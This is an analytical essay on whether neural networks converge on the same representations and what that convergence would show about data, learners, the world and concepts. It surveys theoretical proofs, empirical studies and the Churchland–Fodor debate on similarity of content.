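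Splitting an event does less harm than merging two. If rain produces one of two photographs, chosen at random each time, each photograph is half as common as rain, both overall and together with thunder or sunshine. Because both frequencies are halved, the ratio between them stays the same. The ratio changes if the choice of photograph depends on circumstances, for example if people photograph rain from indoors whenever there is thunder. Real photographs and captions leave things out and depend on circumstances, so the assumption that observations and events correspond one to one is false in practice. Huh and colleagues say their argument holds strictly only when this assumption is true.

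The proof also covers only contrastive learners. The language models that Huh and colleagues compared with vision networks predict the next word, and most of the vision networks weren't contrastive learners either. Huh and colleagues cite evidence that predictive learners also pick up which things occur together, so the result may hold approximately for them. But if it held closely, networks would agree on the whole table of similarities and therefore on distances. A study by You and colleagues found much weaker convergence on distances than on neighbours, which suggests that at least one of the assumptions fails badly enough to matter.

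### When the outputs determine the representation

Language models and most classifiers give a probability for each possible output. They usually calculate it in the same way:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

Here f(x) is the representation of the input in the last hidden layer, g(y) is a vector that the network has learned for the output y, and the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two such networks give the same probabilities for every input, a linear transformation turns one network's f into the other's. Their proof is short:

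1. Take two outputs, u and v, and divide the probability of u by the probability of v. The sums cancel, so the logarithm of the ratio is f(x)·(g(u) − g(v)).
2. The other network, with functions f′ and g′, has the same ratio, so f′(x)·(g′(u) − g′(v)) = f(x)·(g(u) − g(v)).
3. If the representations have M numbers each, repeat this for M pairs of outputs whose difference vectors point in independent directions. This gives M equations, which determine f′(x) from f(x). Their coefficients do not depend on x, so f′(x) = Af(x) for one fixed matrix A.

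The diversity condition requires enough independent directions, which takes at least M + 1 possible outputs, where M is the number of units in the last hidden layer. GPT-2 easily has enough outputs, with about 50,000 tokens and roughly a thousand units in that layer. A classifier with ten labels has enough only if its last hidden layer has nine units or fewer.

With unlimited data and perfect training, both networks would give the true probabilities, so the data would determine the last hidden layer up to the matrix A. This is weaker than the contrastive result, because A can stretch some directions more than others and so change which inputs are neighbours. The theorem also doesn't cover earlier layers. It assumes that both networks have the same inputs and outputs, so it can't explain why a vision network's representations resemble a language model's.

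Roeder and colleagues tested how closely real networks approach this ideal, using a measure that ignores stretching. In networks that learned from CIFAR-10 photographs without labels, similarity increased with the amount of data. It also increased as the number of hidden units rose from 64 to 8,192, as the capacity hypothesis predicts. In four sizes of GPT-2, the last hidden layers were more similar than the earlier layers tested.

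Two networks' outputs must be exactly equal to guarantee that a linear transformation relates their representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two networks can have almost the same output probabilities even when no linear transformation relates their representations. In their construction, the first network gives each label a vector, and each input's representation points closer to the direction of its own label's vector than to that of any other. The second network uses the same vectors but assigns them to the labels in a different order, so labels that were next to each other in the first network can be far apart in the second. If the vectors are long, both networks give each input's own label a probability close to 1, so their outputs barely differ.

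Nielsen and colleagues measured the difference in outputs with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical probabilities. As they increased the length of the label vectors from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The representations stayed just as different, with a correlation-based similarity of about 0.001 or less throughout. Differences between very small probabilities barely affect the divergence, but they carry much of the information about how a network arranges its labels. For example, if one network gives a photograph of a cat a one-in-a-million chance of being a lorry and another gives it one in a billion, that difference adds very little to the divergence.

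They found something similar in networks trained on CIFAR-10. The cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one run, and between automobiles and horses in another. The two runs had almost the same error on test photographs, but the similarity of their representations was only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem because the networks' outputs were not nearly the same, with a divergence of about 1.1. The networks also had only two units in their last hidden layer, which leaves little room for a cluster to be close to several others at once.

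Nielsen and colleagues then defined a stricter measure of the difference in outputs, based on the logarithms of the probabilities, and proved that networks close on this measure must have similar representations. They trained networks with hidden layers of 16 to 256 units on artificial data, from 20 random seeds. Wider networks were closer to each other on this measure and had more similar representations. Training does not require this closeness, so something about wide networks seems to produce it.

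Agreement on labels alone guarantees even less. Dong, Liu and Hu (2019), in *Non-uniqueness phenomenon of object representation in modelling IT cortex*, pointed out that a network can distort its final scores with any increasing function and still choose the same label for every image. If the distortion is nonlinear, the representation behind the scores generally changes nonlinearly too. Still, they found considerable agreement between networks that differed only in their starting weights. A linear transformation of one network's representation accounted for 63% to 88% of the variation in the other's on CIFAR-10, depending on the architecture, and for 54% to 66% on a version with 100 classes. The multitask hypothesis would predict more agreement with 100 classes, but the architectures differed between the two datasets, and the networks may have learned the harder task less completely.

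### A learning rule that selects one solution

Even when many solutions fit the data equally well, the way a network learns may favour one of them. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) describe a case in which this makes two networks' representations agree perfectly. The networks are deep and linear, so no layer applies a rule like replacing negative totals with zero. Fixed matrices before and after the trained layers represent the rest of a larger network. The two networks can have different depths, widths and starting weights. They can also receive the same data in different forms, as long as each form is a reversible linear transformation of the other.

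Almost all the solutions with the lowest error disagree, because a network can stretch the activations in one layer and undo the stretch in the next. But training estimates the slope from a few examples at a time and takes steps of a finite size. To a first approximation, this amounts to minimising

average error + constant × η × average of ‖∇ℓ‖²

where η is the step size and ∇ℓ is the slope of the error on a single example. The slopes for single examples do not vanish even at the lowest average error, because noise in the labels pulls the weights in different directions. The extra term favours solutions where these pulls are weak. Ziyin and Chuang show that, with this term, every hidden layer of one network matches every hidden layer of the other, up to a rotation and a change of scale.

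The following small case shows how this works. Two networks learn to output an object's length and width in centimetres, measured from their averages. Length has a standard deviation of 4 cm and width one of 1 cm, they are uncorrelated, and the noise in the two labels is equally large. Network A receives both measurements in centimetres, while network B receives the length in millimetres. Each network has two hidden units, with activations m₁ × length and m₂ × width, and the output layer divides by m₁ and m₂ again. Any non-zero values of m₁ and m₂ fit equally well. The extra term is proportional to

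B(1/m₁² + 1/m₂²) + 2(16m₁² + m₂²)

where B is the average squared length of the input vector, which is 17 for network A and 1,601 for network B. The minimum is at m₁⁴ = B/32 and m₂⁴ = B/2. In both networks, m₁ is therefore half of m₂, and the hidden activations for length vary twice as much as those for width. The choice of units affects only the overall scale.

With weight decay and infinitely small steps, however, the two hidden layers have different similarity structures, although both networks solve the problem perfectly. Keeping the squared weights as small as possible gives m₁ = m₂ = 1 in network A, so length varies 4 times as much as width. In network B it gives m₁ = √10 and m₂ = 1, so length varies about 12.6 times as much. This is a problem for the simplicity bias hypothesis, because Huh and colleagues name weight decay as one source of the bias that should make networks converge.

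Weight decay is one of six ways that Ziyin and Chuang list for the agreement to break down. It also fails in the following cases:

- The steps are infinitely small, so that traces of the starting weights persist.
- The two networks learn from differently transformed labels.
- Training stops at a solution that does not have the lowest error.
- One network's input contains extra features that matter for the labels.
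- The shared solution is so sensitive to small changes in the weights that training with finite steps can't settle there.

According to a footnote, the proof requires the remaining errors to be independent of the input. This assumption is doubtful in real tasks, where some inputs are harder than others.

The case of different labels matters most for the Platonic hypothesis. A network that names objects and a model that predicts words have different outputs, so the theorem doesn't cover them, even if photographs and captions were reversible transformations of each other. The match between all layers is also less impressive because, as Ziyin and Chuang explain, the intermediate layers only rotate what they receive and do little useful computation, whereas different layers in a practical network do different work.

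Some evidence suggests that the effect extends beyond linear networks. In *Neural Thermodynamics*, where the theorem first appeared, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) trained pairs of six-layer networks on differently transformed images of handwritten digits. The layers of the two networks became almost perfectly aligned, whether the networks were linear or nonlinear. Two vision transformers of different sizes, trained on ImageNet, were also aligned, though less closely.

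Ziyin and Chuang say their mechanism differs from all three pressures, because every solution in their model computes the same function with the same capacity. This seems correct if "simple" describes the function a network computes. But their mechanism is still an inductive bias, and it works only if both networks learn in a similar way.

### The same picture from two different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that have the same outputs but arose in different ways. Each network draws one picture by taking a pixel's position and its distance from the centre and outputting the pixel's colour. The complete picture therefore shows the network's output for every possible input, and each hidden unit's activations can also be displayed as a picture.

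Some of these networks come from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and an algorithm produced variations by changing their networks' weights and adding units and connections. Visitors had no target and could pursue whatever looked interesting. One result was a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then gave the same layered architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The trained network's picture looks identical to the original.

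The hidden units differ between the two networks. In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the overall shape and to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output, the hidden units show irregular patches, and similar weight changes distort the picture and usually break its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it encodes the two sides separately, and entangled, because features that should vary independently affect one another.

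Kumar and colleagues think it unlikely that the trained network contains the same features in different directions and that only its individual units look disorderly. The network still appeared disorganised when they looked at the main directions of variation and when they changed many weights at once in random directions. They found the same contrast for two other Picbreeder images.

This is good evidence that identical outputs for every possible input do not determine a network's internal organisation. It is weaker evidence against convergence, because it compares a bred network with a trained one and does not show that two networks trained by gradient descent would differ as much from each other. They might converge on the same kind of disorder. The bred network also drew many other pictures before the skull, all chosen by people who probably liked symmetrical and recognisable shapes.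 The difference could come from that history as much as from the method of changing the weights.

A network that draws one picture also has only one narrow task, and the multitask hypothesis predicts the least agreement between networks trained that way. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have similar problems. They report that GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that its addition depended on what it was adding. They say such failures are harder to find in newer models, but argue that a model could answer correctly and still have fractured internal representations.

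### Shared architecture and the amount of data

The theoretical results show what the learner can contribute, but not how much it contributes in large networks. Comparing networks before training is one way to find out. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that the average CKA between language models of 1.5 to 72 billion weights was 0.864 for untrained models and 0.612 for trained ones. It concludes that the agreement left after training comes from shared architecture and data statistics.

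The first part of that conclusion is stronger than the results justify. Two untrained networks can have similar representations because both preserve much of the similarity structure of their inputs. Training could replace that structure with a different one that the networks also share, in which case the lower score would come mostly from learning. CKA also tends to be high for wide layers even without real agreement. Using a different measure, Dravid and colleagues found few matching units in untrained networks. Still, because untrained models can score high, a high CKA between trained language models is not by itself evidence that they learned the same things.

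*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares FLAN-T5, whose encoder reads in both directions, with three models in which each word can draw only on earlier words. CKA was consistently higher among those three than between any of them and FLAN-T5, and architecture predicted CKA better than developer or data source did. The neighbour score did not separate the models this way. This is at most a hint that architecture affects distances more than neighbourhoods, because there were only four models and architecture is closely tied to the training objective.

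There is also evidence that data affects convergence. Bangachev and colleagues divide a representation into a signal that all networks share, a bias from architecture and training, and noise from having too few examples. If this is right, networks should agree more about things that are common in the data. They compared language models with networks that turn text into vectors, and found more agreement on frequent English words than on rare ones. The pattern was consistent with noise that shrinks as one over the square root of a word's frequency, which is how the error of an average shrinks as the sample grows. Frequent words may differ from rare ones in other ways, such as having more meanings, but architecture alone does not easily explain the result, since each network used the same architecture for all the words.

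### Dividing the credit

The main results assign different shares to the data, the task and the learner:

| Result | Data | Task | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive proof | Fix every similarity, up to a constant | Makes similarity depend on what occurs together | Has to be able to represent the result |
| Linear identifiability | Fix the last hidden layer up to a linear transformation, if training is perfect | Has to be the same for both networks | Settles any remaining stretch |
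| Deep linear networks | Affect the shared solution, but reversible changes to the input do not | Changes the solution if the labels change | Selects the shared solution among many |
| Skull networks | Are the same for the finished networks | Is the same for the finished networks | Accounts for the difference, along with the network's history |

The causes work together, so their shares cannot be turned into percentages. In the deep linear networks, the spread of the inputs determines which hidden layer has the weakest pulls, but this matters only because the learning rule favours weak pulls. The data and the task mainly constrain what a network computes, while how it organises that computation internally depends much more on the learner.

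The second premise of the argument from convergence, that the learners share no built-in features that would explain their agreement, is therefore too strong. Networks agree partly because they have similar architectures and learning rules. But the data also play a large role. In the weather example, the contrastive learner has no built-in preference for placing thunder near rain. If thunder occurred mostly in sunshine, the same learner would place it near sunshine.

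## Do networks converge on the world or on the human record of it?

The data help to make networks agree, but most of the data come from the world by way of people, who chose what to photograph and what to write about. Three claims are easy to run together here:

- The data claim: networks share the statistics of their data, such as which things occur together and how often.
- The human-record claim: networks share structure that people put into the data by describing and selecting things.
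- The world claim: networks share structure that the world has however people describe it.

The data claim does not explain why the data have those statistics. The other two claims offer explanations, and each could be right about a different part of the same representation. A language model might place whales near dolphins because the animals are alike, and owls near wisdom because of how people write about owls.

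Most similarity scores are direct evidence only for the data claim. The same is true of the contrastive proof, which derives similarities from how often observations occur together. Huh and colleagues allow an event in the proof to be any variable that indexes observations, "with no further physical meaning", and on that interpretation the proof would apply equally well to a library of fiction.

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, argue that the world cannot supply all of the structure that networks share. In their example, "dragon" lies near "serpent" and "monster" in English, and the same holds for the Portuguese words and for pictures of these things. Dragons don't exist, so they can't explain this pattern. Ramidi and Scharp conclude that shared structure is no evidence that networks represent the fundamental structure of reality. That seems right,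 but Huh and colleagues make the weaker claim that networks converge on a statistical model of events. Such a model could still reflect similarities that exist independently of human descriptions, such as the resemblance between whales and dolphins, even though whales are not fundamental either.

### Colour in text and in photographs

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared colour words in language models with a map of how people see colours. The map, CIELAB, gives each colour three coordinates (lightness, red versus green, and blue versus yellow), and the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. The researchers started from 330 colour samples that 51 speakers of American English had named. For each of the 18 most common colour terms, they averaged the coordinates of the samples with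 that name. They then put the terms into simple sentences like "the skirt is red", ran these through BERT and two similar language models, and averaged the activations for each term.

The similarities between colours in the models agreed loosely with those on the map. Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, and it was 0.24 for BERT's best layer. So if the map puts one pair of colours closer together than another pair, BERT does the same about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers shuffled the colours, no significant correlation remained. Four smaller versions of BERT scored between 0.08 and 0.16, so larger models seem to match the map better.

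A linear map from the words' activations to the CIELAB coordinates did much better, explaining a share of the variation 0.76 higher than with shuffled colours. Huh and colleagues warn that such a map distorts distances and easily overfits with so few colour words. They did not use one when they made colour layouts from text and from neighbouring pixels, and still found a rough match with human perception.

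The language models matched human perception of colour rather than the wavelengths of light. In both BERT and CIELAB, the nearest neighbours of violet include pink and orange. But violet and orange light have very different wavelengths, and no single wavelength looks pink. The structure must have reached the text through people who see colours this way and write accordingly. Abdou and colleagues note that people born blind also know a good deal about which colours are alike, which suggests that they too can learn this from language.

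Human habits of speech also affected the result. Colour terms matched the map less well if they often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", and better if they modify many different nouns. Warm colours matched better than cool ones. Abdou and colleagues connect this to an earlier finding that people communicate warm colours more efficiently, apparently because the objects they care about tend to be warm-coloured and backgrounds cool-coloured.

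Photographs also reflect human perception. Ramidi and Scharp point out that engineers design cameras around human vision. A standard photograph records only wavelengths between about 380 and 780 nanometres, and common compression methods discard details that people rarely notice. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, give the example of bees, which see ultraviolet but not red. A network trained on photographs made for bees would presumably arrange colours differently.

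Still, camera design cannot fully explain the layout from photographs, because surfaces and light also shape it. Neighbouring pixels often belong to the same surface under slightly uneven light, so similar colours will occur together in photographs of almost anything. The colour layout from text is therefore good evidence for the human-record claim, while the layout from photographs probably reflects both the world and the camera, in unknown proportions.

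### Molecules, materials and proteins

Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, looked for convergence in a field where human description matters less. They compared 59 models, counting a random baseline and three general language models entered three times each with different prompts. Some models receive a molecule as a string of characters encoding its atoms and bonds, and others receive the positions of its atoms in space. Protein models receive either an amino acid sequence or a folded structure.

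The main similarity score was a version of CKA that counts only items that are near neighbours in both models. Scores between models that read strings and models that use atomic positions were higher than any that Huh and colleagues had found between vision and language models. Scores between protein models that use sequences and those that use structures were almost twice as high as those of the best such pairs for small molecules. Among models that predict a material's energy, the more accurate ones were also more similar to the most accurate one.

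The agreement on small molecules is less surprising than it sounds, because the two kinds of input contained almost the same information. A string specifies which atoms are bonded, and the test molecules were close to their lowest-energy shapes, so the bonds nearly determined the atoms' positions. This is similar to the ideal case where every photograph corresponds to exactly one word.

The protein result is better evidence that networks converge on the world, because physics determines how a sequence folds, regardless of human vocabulary. The scores may be somewhat inflated, though, because two of the protein models learned from both sequences and structures, and the researchers entered each model twice, once for each kind of input.

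These data also depend more on human theory than their subject suggests. Of the 59 entries, 34 learned from energies and forces that chemists had calculated with density functional theory, an approximate method for solving the equations of quantum mechanics, and most of these calculations used versions of the same approximation. The method is accurate enough that models which agree with it will mostly agree with nature. But if the calculations contain a systematic error, all the models can learn it, and the shared error will raise their similarity score.

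Edamadaka and colleagues also tested whether the agreement extends beyond familiar inputs. They compared the models on materials like those in most of the models' training data, and on larger, more complex molecules far outside it. On the familiar materials, the strong models agreed with one another, while each weak model differed in its own way. Training data mattered more than architecture, since two models with different architectures trained on the same data were more alike than two with the same architecture trained on different data.

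On the unfamiliar molecules, nearly all the models did badly, yet their representations contained almost the same information. The representations were alike because the models had all failed to learn the details needed to describe these molecules. The models now grouped by architecture rather than by training data.

If the world alone determined the representations, the choice of training collection should matter little, since the same physics applies to all of them. Defenders of the world claim can reply that the collections are still too narrow. This is plausible, because as the other models improved, they became more similar to a model trained on five collections, and no other materials model on the list was trained on as many, except a smaller version of that same model. But for now, the data claim explains most of the pattern, and the clearest support for the world claim comes from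 the proteins.

### Language models and brains

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that compared language models with brain scans. In 22 of them, researchers gave a person and a model the same material, such as a story, and fitted a linear map from the model's activations to the person's brain activity. They usually scored the map by the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The review concludes that models and brains may share abstract structure. Several of the studies found that larger models predict brain activity better.

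The trend with size is doubtful. A larger model has more activations, so the linear map has more inputs and can fit brain activity better even if the model has learned nothing relevant. One of the reviewed studies, by Lin and colleagues, controlled for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, and the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Another found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, matched brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions.

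Even a well-established match between networks and human brains would not favour the world claim over the human-record claim, because human brains produced the record. Other animals are a better comparison. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study in which 92 pictures of objects produced similar patterns of activity in human and macaque brains. Macaques do not name objects or read captions, so language cannot explain the similarity, though common ancestry could, since macaques have visual systems much like ours.

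### Convergent realism

Huh and colleagues relate their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth. This view is attractive because a shared world would be a simple explanation for why networks with different designs and data agree. Bosch and colleagues call the explanation parsimonious even though they argue against it. A LessWrong essay, *an ontology of representations limits of universality*, connects this idea to John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that nature has "joints" that any sufficiently capable learner will discover.

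In 1981, the philosopher Larry Laudan argued against convergent realism by pointing out that many successful theories of the past were false. Physicists once explained heat by a fluid called caloric and light by waves in an ether. Both theories made good predictions, but neither caloric nor the ether exists. Networks could likewise predict well and agree with one another without representing what is really there.

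Some realists answer that scientists often kept the structure of such theories after they stopped believing in the things the theories described. Physicists, for example, kept the equations for light waves when they abandoned the ether. This answer suits the Platonic hypothesis, which is only about similarity structure and statistics. It also makes the hypothesis more modest, because worlds that contain very different things could have the same statistics.

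Laudan objected to inferring truth from successful prediction. Agreement is an even weaker basis for inferring truth. The chemistry models, for example, agreed about unfamiliar molecules and were wrong.

Accurate learners also don't have to agree. In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) trained networks from many random seeds on physics problems. The networks tended to converge on one theory as the researchers added more physical systems, but sometimes they split into groups with different theories. On textbook mechanics problems, a network would settle on either a Hamiltonian or a Lagrangian description, two standard formulations that make the same predictions. Only the Lagrangian description still worked on harder, less standard problems, and this narrowing favours realism a little. But Fu and colleagues designed their networks with these two human theories in mind,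 so the result is weaker evidence of what a learner would find unaided.

### Convergence on a system of use

*Reality and Practice*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, accepts that networks are converging but rejects the appeal to Plato. Huh and colleagues compare representations only by how they relate inputs to one another, and the result of their proof is a statistic about which things occur together. Neither the comparison nor the proof requires an ideal reality behind the data.

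The paper's alternative comes from the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. He thought that family resemblance holds many categories together. Games, for instance, resemble one another in overlapping ways, but there may be no feature that all of them share. On this reading, categories are useful ways of compressing experience, and images and words go together because people use words while dealing with the things they see, within limits set by physics. Networks then converge on this practice, and because it keeps changing, the geometry they share reflects it only at one point in time.

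This reading fits colour words and dragons very well, and language models learn mostly from records of human practice. It fits proteins less well, because human practice determines which proteins scientists study but not how those proteins fold. The reading allows for physical limits, which makes it more believable but harder to test, since almost any agreement could come from practice, physics or both. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) more cautiously argues that if convergence shows only that models develop similar useful structures, it leaves open the nature of the underlying reality.

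### Overlapping worlds

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word "Umwelt" for the world as a particular kind of organism perceives it. A tick's Umwelt consists largely of differences in temperature, and a bat's of echoes. Koepke and colleagues suggest that vision and language networks have different but overlapping Umwelten, because the networks share broad categories but arrange the finer detail differently.

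Bosch and colleagues apply the idea more broadly, to explain agreement instead of disagreement. They argue that today's networks and human brains share a human-centred Umwelt. People took the training photographs, mostly of human surroundings, and named the categories. Common architectures also have features inspired by human vision, such as a hierarchy of layers. Vision and language networks can differ from each other and still have far more in common than either has with a bat, so the two proposals are compatible.

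Huh and colleagues concede that AI researchers often aim, knowingly or not, for systems that reason like humans, and that this could cause convergence on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They add that designs succeed partly because they suit the available hardware, which further narrows the range of designs. If so, the networks in these comparisons are not a representative sample of possible learners.

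Bosch and colleagues also argue that learners differ systematically, whereas if realism were true we should expect errors or noise. Many vision networks, for example, recognise objects mainly by texture, while people rely more on shape. A network that identifies dog breeds detects different features from one that finds tumours, and neither is a better model of the world. The difference between texture and shape is a problem for complete convergence, but the dog and tumour example isn't, because Huh and colleagues limit their claim to systems that do well on many tasks.

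It is hard to say what would refute the Umwelt hypothesis. Bosch and colleagues allow that some representations may be universal. Sight, touch and echolocation all reveal solid obstacles, so animals with any of these senses might represent them. Bosch and colleagues would attribute this to overlap between the animals' needs and senses. A realist would say that the needs and senses overlap because the world contains solid obstacles, and I see no experiment on obstacles that could settle which description is better. But experiments can settle how much learners share once they no longer have human senses, categories or designs in common.

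### Data that could decide

Astronomical observations depend little on captions or the human eye, and *The Platonic Universe* (2025) proposes using them to test the Platonic hypothesis. *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (2026) compares 36 pretrained models on matched observations of the same objects, pairing an image from the Subaru telescope with a spectrum or with an image from another survey or telescope. It tracks geometric and scientific alignment separately, which matters because two models could place the same objects close together without encoding the same physical properties. But astronomers still choose where to point their telescopes, and a model first trained on ordinary photographs would also reflect human choices.

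Ramidi and Scharp suggest comparing networks trained on data from different cultures, and comparing human data with recordings from other species. Bosch and colleagues would add smell, echolocation and less familiar architectures. The human-record claim and the world claim lead to different expectations in such tests:

| Test | If agreement comes mainly from the human record | If it comes mainly from the world |
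|---|---|---|
| Text from different cultures or periods | Networks differ wherever usage differs | Differences shrink as the networks improve |
| Sensors unlike human eyes and ears | Agreement with networks trained on ordinary photographs falls sharply | Agreement persists for whatever both kinds of sensor can detect |
| Chemistry models trained on measurements instead of calculations | They differ from existing models wherever the calculations are wrong in a systematic way, and nowhere do the two groups improve towards each other | Both groups approach the same representation as their data become more accurate |

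The most decisive test would probably use a simulated world, which Ramidi and Scharp also propose. Researchers would know its true structure and could generate images, sounds and text from it, then add noise to one kind of data or leave parts of the world out.

They could also make the descriptions misleading. Suppose the simulated world contains two species of mushroom that look alike and share a name, but only one is poisonous, and it grows only under pines. If a network trained on the descriptions separates the two species, it has recovered a distinction that the describers' vocabulary lacks. If it also represents a single species as two because the describers have two names for it, it has learned a distinction that only the describers made. Both could happen in the same network, and the experiment would show how the balance between them changes with more data or a larger model.

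## Does the same similarity structure mean the same concepts?

Concepts are about something, but even a perfect experiment in a simulated world would compare only lists of activations. Agreement between networks therefore bears on where concepts come from only if networks whose activations have similar structure also have similar content. Paul Churchland argued in 1998 that they do, and Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore replied in 1999 that he had measured the wrong thing.

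### Churchland's argument

Churchland's 1998 paper, *Conceptual Similarity across Sensory and Neural Diversity*, took its main examples from the colour networks of Laakso and Cottrell. As Churchland explains in *Neurophilosophy at Work* (2007), his case goes roughly like this:

1. Training divides a network's activation space into regions, one for each category it has learned. Typical members of a category produce activations near the centre of its region, the prototype point.
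2. A prototype point gets its content from where it lies in relation to the other prototype points.
3. Two networks can have different numbers of units, different connections and different senses, and still have prototype points at the same relative distances.
4. Such networks have the same concepts. If the distances only roughly agree, the networks have similar concepts.

He illustrates this with two imaginary networks that sort photographs of faces into four families. Each network has four prototype points, which form the corners of a tetrahedron with six edges. To compare the tetrahedra, he pairs each edge of one, with length AB, with an edge of the other, with length A′B′:

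similarity = 1 − average of |AB − A′B′| / (AB + A′B′)

If five edges have the same length in both networks and the sixth is 2 in one and 3 in the other, the average is (1/5)/6, or about 0.03, and the similarity is 0.97. Unlike Laakso and Cottrell's correlation, this score depends on scale. Doubling every distance in one of two identical networks lowers the score from 1 to 0.67, although the shape is the same, so the distances must be on a common scale before the networks are compared.

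The third step is an empirical claim, and faces may have been a poor example. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, trained a wide range of small networks to test views like Churchland's. The arrangement of face categories varied between networks and did not always reflect which faces look alike. Networks that sorted colours arranged them consistently, in a way that matched human judgements of colour similarity. This may be because colours have a natural order for networks to find, while a handful of faces does not.

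### Why similar content might not be enough

Fodor and Lepore first grant that Churchland can measure similarity of content, then question how useful that would be. The sentence "Nixon is dead" is true if and only if Nixon is dead. Being comatose on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but if "is dead" could mean either, the sentence could be true while Nixon was alive.

Similarity of content also fails to explain what people do. Someone who wants a diamond and believes that a shop sells diamonds has a reason to go in. If she learns that the shop sells only good imitations, she no longer has that reason, even though the imitations are similar to what she wants. Fodor and Lepore argue that similar things are always similar in some respect, and that it can matter which. For example, a landscape with a tiger in it may look much like one without, but the difference matters to anyone walking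 through it.

This objection matters for convergence because networks trained on different kinds of data agree only partly. But it doesn't show that partial agreement is worthless. Two people whose concepts of a dog differ slightly will still behave in much the same way around most dogs, and the similarity of their concepts could explain why. The diamond and tiger examples work because the difference in each matters a great deal to the person. We can't tell from a single similarity score whether two networks differ in a way that matters that much.

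### Why similar activations might not have similar content

Fodor and Lepore's other argument is that Churchland has not measured similarity of content at all:

1. In the kind of space Churchland needs, each axis stands for a property. To place a face far along the nose-width axis is to represent it as having a wide nose, so the face's position has content only because the axis does.
2. The axis can't get its content from the positions of things along it, since those positions get their content from the axis.
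3. The axis might get its content from a causal link to the world, as when red things cause activity along a redness axis. But then DOG could get its content from a causal link to dogs, and its position in the space would be unnecessary.
4. Laakso and Cottrell's method compares spaces without matching their axes, but their axes are units in a network, which correspond to neurons. The method shows how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states.
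5. Whether similar brain states have similar content is a separate question, and Churchland has given no argument that they do.

Fodor and Lepore add that the fifth step holds even if every mental state is a brain state. That assumption implies that brain states of exactly the same kind have the same content, but it implies nothing about states that merely correspond to each other on some measure.

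In their example, a pattern of activity across a group of neurons has the function of making an animal flee. If those neurons are put into a larger brain, with all the connections between them intact, the same pattern may no longer make the animal flee, or do anything at all, because its effect depends on which other neurons the group connects to.

Another of Fodor and Lepore's examples is less convincing. Two people agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but the second also thinks that rocks are more animate than turtles. Fodor and Lepore say that agreement on the shared dimensions would not give these people similar concepts of a rock. They seem to be right, and this counts against Churchland's suggestion that a smaller space can sit inside a larger one. But it doesn't count against comparing all the distances, because the second person's rocks would lie closer to animals, which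 would lower the similarity score.

### Churchland's reply

Churchland answered that Fodor and Lepore were looking for the wrong kind of meaning. They take the content of a concept to be the thing in the world that it is causally linked to, whereas he takes it to be the way the concept portrays the world, which may be quite inaccurate. He also said that his measure compares abstract organisation, not brain states. Two brains could share this organisation even if they differed by billions of neurons, and a machine could share it too.

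This reply is partly persuasive, because an arrangement of prototypes is more abstract than a pattern of firing neurons. But a portrayal can be inaccurate only if it portrays something in particular. On Churchland's view, as Townsend summarises it, a network represents a domain by having a similar structure. A structure may resemble more than one domain, though, and the resemblance alone does not determine which one it represents.

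Churchland took a complaint from another philosopher, Evan Tiffany, more seriously. Comparing distances requires knowing which point in one network corresponds to which point in the other. Laakso and Cottrell paired points that came from the same colour sample. But if content depends only on a network's internal structure, it seems wrong to pair points by their outside causes. The same complaint applies to CKA and the neighbour score, which also require researchers to give both networks matching inputs.

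Churchland solves this by letting the shapes determine the pairing. We lay the longest edge of one unlabeled tetrahedron along the longest edge of the other, then rotate one of them around that edge until the remaining corners coincide. We repeat this with the edge turned end to end, and with a mirror image. If the tetrahedra are identical and irregular, only one pairing of the corners fits perfectly. If they are only similar, the pairing with the smallest mismatch is the best translation.

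### When more than one pairing fits

This procedure doesn't give a unique answer if the structure is symmetrical. Philosophers have long imagined someone who sees colours inverted, so that ripe tomatoes look to her the way grass looks to everyone else. Suppose that red, yellow, green and blue lie at the corners of a square, in that order. Swapping red and green leaves every distance unchanged, because yellow and blue are equally far from both. Of the 24 ways to pair the corners of one such square with those of another, 8 preserve all the distances. The structure alone therefore can't show whether a point in one person's square corresponds to red or to green in the other's.

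If all six distances between the four colours were different, only one of the 24 pairings would preserve them. Human colour space has irregularities. For example, the most vivid yellows are much lighter than the most vivid blues, so swapping yellow and blue would change the distances between colours.

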